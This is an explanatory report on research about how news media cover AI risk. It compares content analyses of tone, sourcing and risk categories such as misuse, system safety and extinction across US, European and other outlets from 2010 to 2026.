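# Public perception of AI risk and how the news media report it

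## What does it mean to say that AI risk is under-reported?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that learn from data and use that learning to classify, recommend, decide or, more recently, write text and make images. AI risk is the harm that these systems do now or could do later, ranging from wrongful arrests to, in the view of some leading researchers, human extinction. Few people outside the industry can examine these systems themselves, so the public learns about the dangers largely second-hand, much of it from the news.

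Critics have long complained that mainstream news plays up AI's commercial benefits and under-reports its dangers. Others complain that it over-reports the dangers. For example, the conservative media monitor NewsBusters objected when ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with AI danger in September 2026 (Bonilla, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, 2026). Testing either complaint requires first defining what counts as under-reporting or over-reporting.

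### Three senses of "under-reported"

"Under-reported" can mean that the press runs too few stories about AI risk, that its stories about AI stress the benefits, or that its stories about risk cover the wrong risks. People who argue about the press often switch between these meanings, though any one can be true of a newspaper without the others.

People who expect very capable AI soon complain most plainly that it gets too little coverage. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, Hashim compared AI with climate change, which newsrooms took decades to cover properly after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that it was real and imminent. He feared the same delay in covering artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites his estimate that only about 20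 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 more cover it part-time. Hashim works for Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he has an interest in the claim that AI is under-reported.

The complaint that coverage favors AI's benefits is about tone and sourcing. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of the research for the Reuters Institute, Nielsen called AI coverage "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". More coverage of that sort would worsen the problem these critics describe.

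Critics who say the press covers the wrong AI risks disagree about which risks deserve more attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of existential risk lets technology executives sidestep harms already known, such as those from data centres and AI in war. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen cites, makes a similar case against what she calls the "AI panic". Hashim, by contrast, objects to journalists who dismiss the prospect of AGI as a marketing stunt. More coverage of extinction warnings would satisfy Hashim but not Lennard.

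### Kinds of AI risk

Present harms are those that AI already causes. In September 2026 a Tennessee grandmother sued for $10 million after six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota that she had not committed. Her case depends on an alleged false match by facial recognition software (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

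Misuse means that a person uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. Another example is a chatbot that advises terrorists on biological weapons. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found this danger mentioned in a very few articles from left-leaning US outlets.

System safety risk comes from the AI system's own failures or dangerous capabilities, including loss of human control. An example from the same collection of articles is the worry that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT relies on crude safeguards that break easily.

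Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all people. In 2023, researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (CNN, 2023). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the odds of extinction at over 10% within a decade, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. These are personal judgements, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

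The four kinds overlap because each is defined by something different: when the harm happens, who intends it, what goes wrong inside the system, or how many people die. A cyberattack carried out last week with an AI tool is both misuse and a present harm. Anyone who counts stories therefore needs a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule affects the count. Allaham and colleagues used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications. Extinction doesn't have its own category. Articles about it fall under system safety, together with articles about ChatGPT's weak safeguards, so the total for that category doesn't measure how much attention extinction gets.

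### How a content analysis works

Most of the evidence about AI coverage comes from content analysis, in which researchers code a defined sample of news items by fixed rules to count features such as topic or tone. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 peer-reviewed articles from this young field, published between 2020 and 2025.

Researchers begin by choosing outlets, dates and search terms. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, searched The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo for "A.I.", "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They kept an article if a term occurred at least twice in the body, or once in the title or short description, which left 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, applied a stricter test to one year of The New York Times,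 The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. They kept an article only if a news database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph dealt with it. This left 208 articles, nearly half of them from the Journal.

These rules matter because many news articles mention AI without being about it. The Pew Research Center (2025) looked at which pages its respondents visited and found that 52% had opened at least one news page containing an AI-related term, but only 8% had opened an article that dealt with AI in depth or as its main focus. A broad search also picks up stock market reports that name an AI company in passing. But a narrow search can miss relevant articles. The data behind *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) include 127 articles that mention ChatGPT but never mention AI.

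The next step is to write a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every article. Vicsek and colleagues used one with 40 variables, including whether the article referred to benefits or to costs and whom it cited. They counted a possible harm the same as a certain one, unless the article called it unlikely. That choice is defensible, but the resulting count doesn't distinguish speculative worries from documented injuries.

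Then several people code the same articles separately, to check that the codebook and not the individual reader is producing the answers. Vicsek and colleagues trained three graduate students and compared their work on part of the sample. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and agree on 90 of them about whether the article mentions extinction. If they both answer yes for 45 articles and no for 45, they would disagree on about 50% of articles by chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If they both answer yes for only 5 and no for 85, chance disagreement drops to about 18% and alpha falls to 0.45, because two people who nearly always answer no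 will agree most of the time whatever they read. This makes rare topics hard to code reliably, and extinction has usually been a rare topic. Vicsek and colleagues' scores generally exceeded 0.80. Nguyen and Hekman reported 0.82 across two people and a computer program that sorted articles by their vocabulary.

Human coders can manage hundreds of articles, or a few thousand. Vicsek and colleagues note that news coverage of AI grew so much after ChatGPT's release that most researchers turned to headlines or partial texts. A headline may omit a risk that the article mentions. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process whole articles in bulk. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. To test the model, they first coded 300 articles by hand for whether each reported any effect of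 AI on people or society, then compared its answers with their own. It scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It averaged 0.90 when sorting harms into the seven risk categories, but scored only 0.76 for the category that covers over-reliance on AI.

Those scores are good, but a model's errors can still all go in the same direction. The researchers found an effect of AI in 77% of the articles they coded by hand, but GPT-4o found one in only 67% of the full collection. Chance variation in a sample of 300 can explain a difference of about five points, so the model probably missed effects that a person would have recorded. The collection is also incomplete, as the researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls.

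### The choice of denominator

Even a perfect count leaves open what to divide it by. The figures below are invented. They describe one newspaper in two different years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Articles about AI | 500 | 2,000 |
| AI articles that mention harm | 200 | 500 |
| AI articles that mention extinction | 20 | 40 |
| Extinction as a share of all news | 0.2% | 0.4% |
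| Extinction as a share of AI news | 4% | 2% |
| Extinction as a share of AI news that mentions harm | 10% | 8% |

This newspaper published twice as many extinction stories in the second year. Their share of all its AI news halved, while their share of its stories about AI risks fell slightly.

Real studies show the same divergence. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for language that treats AI as a race between rivals. They report in *Contending Frames* that the number of articles using such language kept growing, while their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. In Allaham and colleagues' collection, 12,385 articles reported a negative effect of AI, or 40% of all the AI articles and 59% of those in which the model found any effect. Neither percentage measures the share of all news devoted to AI's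 harms, which is the share at issue in the complaint about volume.

Calling AI risk "under-reported" means comparing its coverage with the amount the speaker thinks is right, which critics seldom state. Hashim wants attention in proportion to what is at stake if AGI is near, while Lennard compares coverage with the damage already done. Coverage could also be compared with the space given to similar dangers or with a count of recorded incidents, and the choice of standard largely determines whether the press is judged to neglect AI risk or exaggerate it. Incident counts can themselves depend on news coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for instance, sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but its data come from media reports, so a harm that no journalist noticed would be missing from the count as well as from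 the news.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Communication researchers have studied for decades how the amount and slant of news coverage affect the public. Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on how important people think an issue is. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. For example, an accurate report on software that reads hospital scans can use a benefit frame, stressing the tumours it finds, or a harm frame, stressing the patients it misdiagnoses.

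Agenda-setting affects how important people think an issue is, which is different from their opinion of it. Someone who has read about AI every day for a month may rank it among the most important issues of the time and still think it is a good thing. Framing is more closely related to opinion, but Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely, if ever, simply adopt a frame from the news, and that the effect depends on education, experience of the topic, values and general outlook. A radiographer who uses scanning software every day, for example, has better evidence about it than a news article can provide. A count of frames therefore describes only the coverage, and only surveys and experiments can show how people respond to it.

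### AI news volume since 2010

The main data on the volume of AI coverage come from Vicsek and colleagues, who counted articles with AI as a main subject in the three US dailies from 2010 to 2024.

- From 2010 to 2015 the dailies published very little about AI. Growth had begun elsewhere: in the four outlets that Nguyen and Hekman studied, two of them technology titles, the number of articles nearly quadrupled over those years from a low base.
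- From about 2016 coverage in the dailies climbed steadily, and it peaked in 2019. Nguyen and Hekman's outlets peaked a year earlier, in 2018.
- After 2019 coverage dipped, with some fluctuation. The 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded in detail, from July 2021 to June 2022, date from this trough.
- OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and coverage surged in 2023. In the larger set of outlets behind *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the monthly average went from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Forbes, which had covered AI more than any other site in the set, still published over six times as much as before. Fox News had hardly covered the subject: only about 1% of its articles in the set date from the six months before the release.

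## Does the news dwell more on AI's benefits or on its risks?

Most studies of tone find more favourable articles about AI than unfavourable ones. The gap is large in business and trade publications and in worldwide samples, but smaller or absent in general US newspapers. Several studies also find that coverage has grown more critical. Tone is only a rough guide to how much attention the press gives to AI's dangers, since an article can be unfavourable simply because an AI product doesn't work.

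### Coverage before ChatGPT

Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage. Most found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", in a phrase that Nielsen quotes. Economic framing treats AI as a matter of growth, investment and competition between companies rather than, say, safety or civil rights. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, an overview from the German research institute CAIS, similarly describes the tone of reporting as "positive-optimistic and benefit-oriented".

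One study in the German overview, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analysed 30 years of New York Times articles about AI. According to Karanouh's summary in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), optimism outweighed pessimism by two or three to one throughout, even as worries about loss of control, ethics and the effect on work became more common.

### Three US dailies in the last year before ChatGPT

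Vicsek and colleagues looked most closely at this period, studying 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits, such as good results and opportunities, dominated in 46% of the articles, drawbacks, such as difficulties, problems and risks, in 37%, and neither in 17%. About half of all the articles leaned one way but also mentioned the other side, while 18% mentioned only benefits and 15% only drawbacks.

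The three newspapers differed sharply:

| | Mainly costs | Neither | Mainly benefits | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 50% | 21% | 29% | 48 |
| The New York Times | 43% | 18% | 38% | 60 |
| The Wall Street Journal | 27% | 15% | 58% | 100 |

The overall lead for benefits comes entirely from the business-oriented Journal, where coverage was favourable by two to one. Coverage in the Post and the Times together was mildly critical, with 46% of articles focusing mainly on AI's drawbacks and 34% on its benefits.

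The papers also stressed different things. The Journal wrote far more about economic gains and mentioned most kinds of downside in only a small share of its articles. The Post discussed power, regulation and ethics more often than the Times, which wrote more about technical limits.

Technical limits were the most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of articles. One Times article, for example, described how far IBM's Watson had fallen short of the company's grand plans. Concerns about power and oversight appeared in 27%, bias and inequality in 25%, and surveillance or privacy in 20%. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The 37% of articles that stressed drawbacks therefore includes many that criticised AI for doing too little rather than warning that it might do too much.

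Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they define as grandiose expectations, often expressed in superlatives. Most articles contained none, and the rest usually had only a sentence or two, connected with someone in the industry. Disappointment that AI had not met earlier promises was more common. Even the Journal, despite its favourable coverage, ran articles attacking AI hype. These findings give little support to the charge that these newspapers inflated AI's promise in the year studied.

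Articles were more optimistic when they looked ahead. About 41% compared the present with the future, and the great majority of these expected AI to improve things in at least some respects. In articles that dealt only with the present, drawbacks were more common than benefits (48% to 39%).

These results come from three elite newspapers during a lull in AI coverage. Television, local papers and conservative outlets other than the Journal may have treated the subject differently.

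### Tone and the people quoted

The sharpest contrast in the study concerns sources. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it discussed. They included university researchers working on the product, who may hope for funding or be attached to their own work.

| People quoted | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 21% | 71% | 52 |
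| Invested sources and others | 32% | 46% | 115 |
| No invested source | 71% | 12% | 41 |
| Anyone currently at a company | 30% | 51% | 155 |
| Experts outside companies | 34% | 43% | 134 |
| Former company employees | 56% | 31% | 32 |
| Politicians or officials | 63% | 14% | 35 |
| Activists | 88% | 13% | 8 |

Each article falls into exactly one of the top three rows. The other rows overlap, because one article may quote both an executive and a politician. Four in five articles quoted at least one invested source, which is consistent with the reliance on industry that Brennen and co-authors found in UK coverage in 2018. Activists appeared in eight articles.

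In the table, about 29% of the articles that quoted an invested source mainly stressed AI's drawbacks, compared with 71% of those that quoted none. These figures can't establish that invested sources make articles favourable, because the subject of a story may determine both its tone and its sources. A reporter who covers a product launch will naturally call the developer, and one who covers a biased algorithm will call its critics.

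In the 21% of articles that quoted only invested sources yet stressed costs, a close reading showed that the journalists voiced their own negative opinions. This was most common in the Times, where 38% of articles with only invested sources stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Journal. Both percentages come from small groups of articles, but they suggest that what editors expect of reporters can matter as much as whom the reporters quote.

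### The first months after ChatGPT

Early studies of coverage after ChatGPT's release seem to disagree. Karanouh collected headlines about AI from 100 popular outlets, mainly in the United States and Europe, between late November 2022 and the end of March 2023. After she removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 7,989 headlines remained. The software VADER classified 43% of them as positive, 38% as neutral and 19% as negative.

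VADER looks up individual words in a list and adds up their scores, so it misjudges some threats. It classified the headline "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. When Karanouh classified the headlines containing the word "job" herself, she found nearly twice as many negative ones as VADER had. Those headlines are a small part of the collection, and she was the only person to reclassify them, but her check suggests that the 19% figure for negative headlines is too low.

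Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, grouped 671 UK headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. They found the portrayal of AI "at times paradoxical", with headlines presenting it both as a promising answer to society's problems and as an imminent danger to society. If a program scored these headlines as positive or negative based on their words, the average score would not show that both kinds were prominent.

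*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined more than 49,000 sentences from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. It used frame semantics, which groups sentences by the kind of situation their words describe. After the release, articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks, and the kinds of threat they described also changed.

This finding is compatible with Karanouh's. The sentence study measured a change in coverage, whereas Karanouh measured the balance of tone only after the release, so coverage could have become more focused on danger and still been favourable overall. Discussing all three studies, Vicsek and colleagues read the British headlines and the sentence analysis as signs that concerns had become more prominent, and Karanouh's count as evidence that positive coverage still outweighed negative coverage.

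### Tone in North America and elsewhere, 2022 to 2024

A larger study of whole articles found less favourable coverage. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American outlets were The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Canada's The Globe and Mail. Piper and Pearman used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify each article's portrayal of AI as positive, negative or neutral.

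In North America, 33% of the judgements were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. The coefficients in the paper's statistical model imply that about 25% of the North American judgements were positive and 42% neutral. In the other regions, 52% to 58% were positive. By this measure, leading North American newspapers portrayed AI unfavourably more often than favourably, even though more than a third of the articles came from the Journal.

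Vicsek and colleagues studied three of the same four newspapers and found that they had dwelt more on benefits than on risks. The emphasis appears to have reversed after ChatGPT, but the two studies define tone differently, so part of the gap may come from the method. Piper and Pearman also had people check the quality of the models' keywords, but reported no such check on the judgements of tone.

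The researchers got those keywords by asking the models to state the moral of each story, in effect why someone had told it, and to reduce the moral to a few words. Keywords such as "risk", "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were more common for North American articles, while "prosperity", "progress" and "cooperation" were more common for articles from elsewhere. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North America, but the gap fell to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the more negative tone of the articles there. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of North American journalism rather than a special fear of AI.

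Tone also varied by industry. North American articles were most negative about AI in politics, and leaned negative about its use in media, entertainment and law. They were generally more positive about AI in healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance. A newspaper with a large business section may therefore seem positive about AI simply because of which industries it covers.

### A slow decline in tone

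*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, examined whether coverage became more negative over a longer period. Paluch analysed 14,752 articles from US news outlets and magazines with LIWC-22, a program that scores a text's emotional tone by comparing its words with fixed lists. Another word list measured whether talk about the future leaned towards hope or threat. Paluch registered in advance his prediction that both scores would rise.

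Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while talk about the future became more hopeful by 0.026 standard deviations a year. (A standard deviation measures how widely the articles' scores vary.) Both changes are very small, and an ordinary reader would not notice the decline in tone from one year to the next. Over seven years, that decline adds up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, so an article of average tone in early 2018 would have been more positive than roughly 59% of articles at the end of 2024.

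Like the three dailies before ChatGPT, these outlets could be gloomier about AI's present than about its future. Tone declined similarly in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, but hopeful talk grew most in centrist ones.

Paluch found little sign that product releases abruptly changed coverage. He compared the trend in tone over the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Tone worsened reliably only after GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020. The program scores every word in an article, including words that have nothing to do with AI, so grim news about the pandemic could have contributed. After ChatGPT's release the overall trend didn't change reliably, because tone improved in left-leaning and centrist outlets but worsened in right-leaning ones.

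The thesis may miss some later coverage because Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". By 2023, many articles referred only to ChatGPT or generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Worldwide samples remained more favourable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament, covers 293,729 articles published by mainstream outlets around the world from January 2022 to July 2025. A machine-learning program sorted the articles by sentiment. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, followed by neutral ones, and fewer than 30% were negative.

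In the examples in their report, positive headlines often concerned investment in start-ups or prizes they had won, while negative headlines included insolvencies and funding shortages. An article about an AI company running out of money isn't a warning about AI, so the negative share can't be used to estimate how much these outlets wrote about risk.

The same problem arises in a smaller study with human coders. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) examined 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. Its three authors, all trained journalists, judged the tone of each headline and subheading, and classified 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative.

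One headline classified as negative, "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", presents a failure to use the technology as the problem. Of the articles about companies that use little or no AI, 78% were negative, and these made up about a fifth of all negative articles. Some described principled refusals, including that of a businessman who disliked the technology from the start. Others treated companies that had not adopted AI as laggards.

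The Danish results confirm the contrast between specialist and general outlets. In trade publications, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative. In national news media, the figures were 38% and 34%, even though that group includes Børsen, a business daily. Local media published no negative articles at all.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of subject. Regulation was the main theme of 18% of the national articles but only 6% of those in trade publications, which wrote mostly about strategy and technology. Among articles about efficiency and financial results, 72% were positive. Because the whole sample is about AI in business, the overall figure of 47% probably overstates how favourable Danish coverage of AI was in general.

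The most recent figures come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies and other organisations. Its reports are partly marketing to clients who want to know how to communicate about AI, though that gives it no obvious reason to prefer one result. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets during 2025. It found that 57% were positive, with peaks around model launches, conferences and large investments. Among articles about investment in AI, 69% were positive.

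*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's count of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. The positive share had fallen to 47% and the negative share had risen from 13% to 28%, so positive articles outnumbered negative ones by less than two to one, down from more than four to one. Mentions of AI's opportunities still outnumbered mentions of its risks by 67% to 33%, compared with 72% to 28% the year before.

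Sanchis attributes the change to stories about AI in warfare, cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits and job losses. These stories are much more directly about harm than the insolvency stories in the European sample. The comparison isn't exact, since the firm covered 45 markets in 2026 and compared half a year with a full year, but changes in the sample would have to be large to double the negative share.

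### Why the counts differ

The studies that report a full balance used different texts and different judges:

| Study | Coverage | Text and judge | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–22 | Whole article, people | 46% | 37% |
| Karanouh | Popular outlets, mostly US and European, 2022–23 | Headline, word-scoring software | 43% | 19% |
| Piper and Pearman | Four North American dailies, 2022–24 | Whole article, language models | 25% | 33% |
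| Vestergaard and colleagues | AI in Danish companies, 2025 | Headline and subheading, people | 47% | 21% |
| CARMA | 37 markets, 2025 | Article, media-measurement firm | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 45 markets, first half of 2026 | Article, media-measurement firm | 47% | 28% |

Geography accounts for part of the spread. If outlets in China, India and the Middle East portray AI positively more than half the time and those in North America a quarter of the time, a worldwide sample will look much more favourable than an American one. CARMA's worldwide figures therefore don't show how the American press portrays AI, nor do Piper and Pearman's American figures show how the world's press does.

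The two studies that scored only headlines and subheadings found about 20% of items unfavourable, while the two that scored whole articles found at least 33%. This may be because about half of the articles in the three US dailies leaned one way but mentioned the other side, and a headline rarely has room for both. But the headline studies also covered different outlets, and none of the four studies scored the same articles both ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from scoring only headlines.

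The definition of tone also matters. The Danish team began with a five-point scale from strongly positive to strongly negative. In a first trial on ten articles, all three coders agreed on the tone of only 25% of those they assessed. They agreed more often after switching to three categories, but could no longer distinguish mild unease from outright alarm. They tested the new scale on the same ten articles, which is a weak test because they had already discussed their disagreements about them.

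Language models' classifications also depend on the definitions they are given. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), a study of science news in general, used GPT-4o-mini to classify articles by sentiment. The model classified 53% of articles as positive when the instructions defined the categories, and 61% when they did not. That eight-point difference is nearly as large as the fall in positive coverage that CARMA measured between 2025 and 2026.

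The same study lets us compare AI coverage with science news in general. If most science news is positive, a favourable balance in AI coverage may reflect how journalists write about new research and products rather than special treatment of AI. Other kinds of news tend to be more negative. Piper and Pearman compared their AI articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but weren't about AI. In North America, 41% of these were negative, compared with 33% of the AI articles, which suggests that newspapers there cover AI less negatively than other subjects.

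That comparison has a weakness, however, because it is unclear what the language models were judging when they labelled an article on another subject negative. The instructions printed in the paper ask how each story represents AI, and the paper gives no separate wording for the articles on other subjects. Some of those articles mentioned AI only in passing, and others, such as articles about Air India, matched the search by accident.

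## Which AI risks does the press cover, and which does it leave out?

When journalists report harm from AI, they write most often about jobs and the economy, or about people who misuse the technology. They write much less about extinction and over-reliance on AI, and hardly at all about environmental damage. The most detailed evidence comes from two overlapping studies in which Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms in tens of thousands of articles by type.

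### Sorting harms by type

The collection of 31,252 articles spans the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Allaham and colleagues searched a worldwide news database for 40 terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "facial recognition". A few terms, including "virtual reality" and "weapons system", can also match articles that have little to do with AI.

GPT-4o picked out the articles that described any effect of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles, about three per article. GPT-4o then assigned each summary to one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The researchers checked the summaries for 50 articles by hand and found problems with two.

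One article can count towards several domains, and a single sentence about a risk is enough for it to count. An article about office software that ends with a line about machines escaping human control counts towards system safety as much as a long investigation of that danger. The figures therefore measure how often journalists mention a risk, which they do more often than they make it their main subject.

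The paper is unclear about which categories GPT-4o used in the last step. According to the main text, it sorted the summaries by the MIT repository's own subcategories, but the instructions in the appendix list a different set of 32 categories, with no explanation of how they map onto the seven domains. The same list appears in the researchers' earlier study, so they may have printed the wrong instructions. GPT-4o did well when the researchers tested it on this step, and perfectly for system safety, so the totals are probably sound whichever list it used.

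### US coverage by domain

The appendix gives the number of US articles in each domain:

| Domain | What it includes | Articles | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Jobs, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation, energy use | 2,982 | 37.4% | 16.2% |
| Misuse | Disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 2,484 | 31.1% | 13.5% |
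| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, hateful or violent content | 1,616 | 20.2% | 8.8% |
| System safety | Loss of control, dangerous capabilities, unreliable or opaque systems | 1,604 | 20.1% | 8.7% |
| Misinformation | False information that AI produces or spreads unintentionally | 1,560 | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 1,151 | 14.4% | 6.3% |
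| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, emotional dependence, loss of human agency | 731 | 9.2% | 4.0% |

The last column depends on the total number of US articles, which the paper doesn't give. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the earlier of the team's two studies, lists 18,399. Its counts for the six countries add up to 31,252, exactly the later paper's total, so the two studies almost certainly share these articles. About 43% of the US articles reported harm, and 20.1% of those mentioned system safety, or 8.7% of all US articles about AI. Across the six countries, the share is 7.6% (2,366 of 31,252).

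The 8.7% figure for the system safety domain is too high an estimate of how often American journalists mention loss of control, because the domain also covers software that fails under unusual conditions, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and debates about whether AI deserves rights.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in the most articles partly because the domain is so broad. An article counts if it mentions lost jobs, a race between AI companies, the devaluation of human art or a gap in the law. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, since system safety is also a broad domain and appears in about half as many articles.

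Human-computer interaction received the least coverage in all six countries. This domain includes people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency, grow emotionally dependent on one, or hand over decisions they would once have made themselves. GPT-4o was least accurate in this domain, so its share is less certain than the others.

Allaham and colleagues compared these results with the documents behind the MIT repository, most of them by researchers. Misinformation is the least common of the seven domains in those documents and appears in 46% of them, whereas the press mentions it more often than privacy or over-reliance. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society and researchers more on the technology. But only the rankings can be compared, not the percentages, because the repository's documents are lists of AI risks, and a list that aims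 to be complete will include far more risks than a news article.

Journalists were writing about some of these dangers well before ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish coverage, cites an earlier finding by Nguyen that 47% of articles centred on AI between 2010 and 2022 explicitly addressed a risk. That is higher than the 40% of articles reporting harm in the six-country collection, even though Nguyen counted only four risks: cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance and biased data. Unemployment and loss of control were not included. The difference may come from how the articles were chosen, since an article centred on AI has more room to discuss the dangers than one that happens to contain a search term.

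### Differences between countries

Misuse was the most common domain in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common only in the United States and South Africa, but it ranks first across the collection because American outlets supplied 64% of the articles that reported harm.

The country totals from the earlier study also make it possible to compare how often each country's outlets reported harm in the first place:

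| Country | AI articles reporting harm | System safety, share of those | System safety, share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 20.1% | 8.7% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| South Africa | 43% | 18.4% | 7.9% |
| Australia | 47% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Israel | 19% | 21.4% | 4.2% |
| India | 25% | 14.8% | 3.8% |

Israeli outlets seldom reported that AI did harm, but the articles that did so mentioned system safety more often than those in any other country studied. Because there were so few of these articles, Israel has one of the lowest shares for system safety among all articles about AI. India's low figures fit the favourable tone that Piper and Pearman found there.

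Some of these national differences may be differences between newspapers. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles that reported harm, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South African outlets emphasise socioeconomic harm because social justice is particularly important in the country, but editorial preferences at the Daily Maverick could also explain the emphasis.

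The collection also includes only articles in English, so it leaves out coverage in Hindi, Hebrew and Zulu. It is further limited to articles that the researchers' software could retrieve without a subscription. The Wall Street Journal, which supplied much of the evidence on tone, isn't among the 18 US outlets that contributed most of the American articles.

### Where extinction ranks

The earlier study is more useful on extinction because the MIT domains have no separate category for it. Allaham and colleagues used 42,853 English-language articles from the same months, drawn from 27 countries. Nearly three quarters of the articles come from the same six countries, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

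This time the researchers built their own categories, starting from an existing classification of AI risks. Two of them read 1,060 summaries of negative effects and assigned each to a category, adding new ones when none fitted. They combined the categories into 12 broad groups, then had GPT-4o sort the remaining summaries. They reported figures only for the six groups in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases the researchers had identified themselves.

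Existential risk came fifth of the six, appearing in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that reported harm:

- Societal risks, such as damage to jobs, deception and interference in elections, appeared in 50.6%.
- Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%.
- Cognitive risks appeared in 14.2%. This group combines over-reliance with harm to mental health and the loss of human creativity, which helps explain why it ranks higher than human-computer interaction does in the six-country study.
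- Content safety risks, such as child abuse material and hate speech, appeared in 8.3%.
- Environmental risks came last, at 1.9%.

Existential risk accounts for about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI, or roughly 1,180 articles over nearly three years. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because about a quarter of the test-set summaries that GPT-4o labelled existential belonged elsewhere, while it missed only two of the 38 that the researchers had classified as existential. The category also includes loss of control that leads to war, and AI that works against human interests, so not every article in it mentions extinction.

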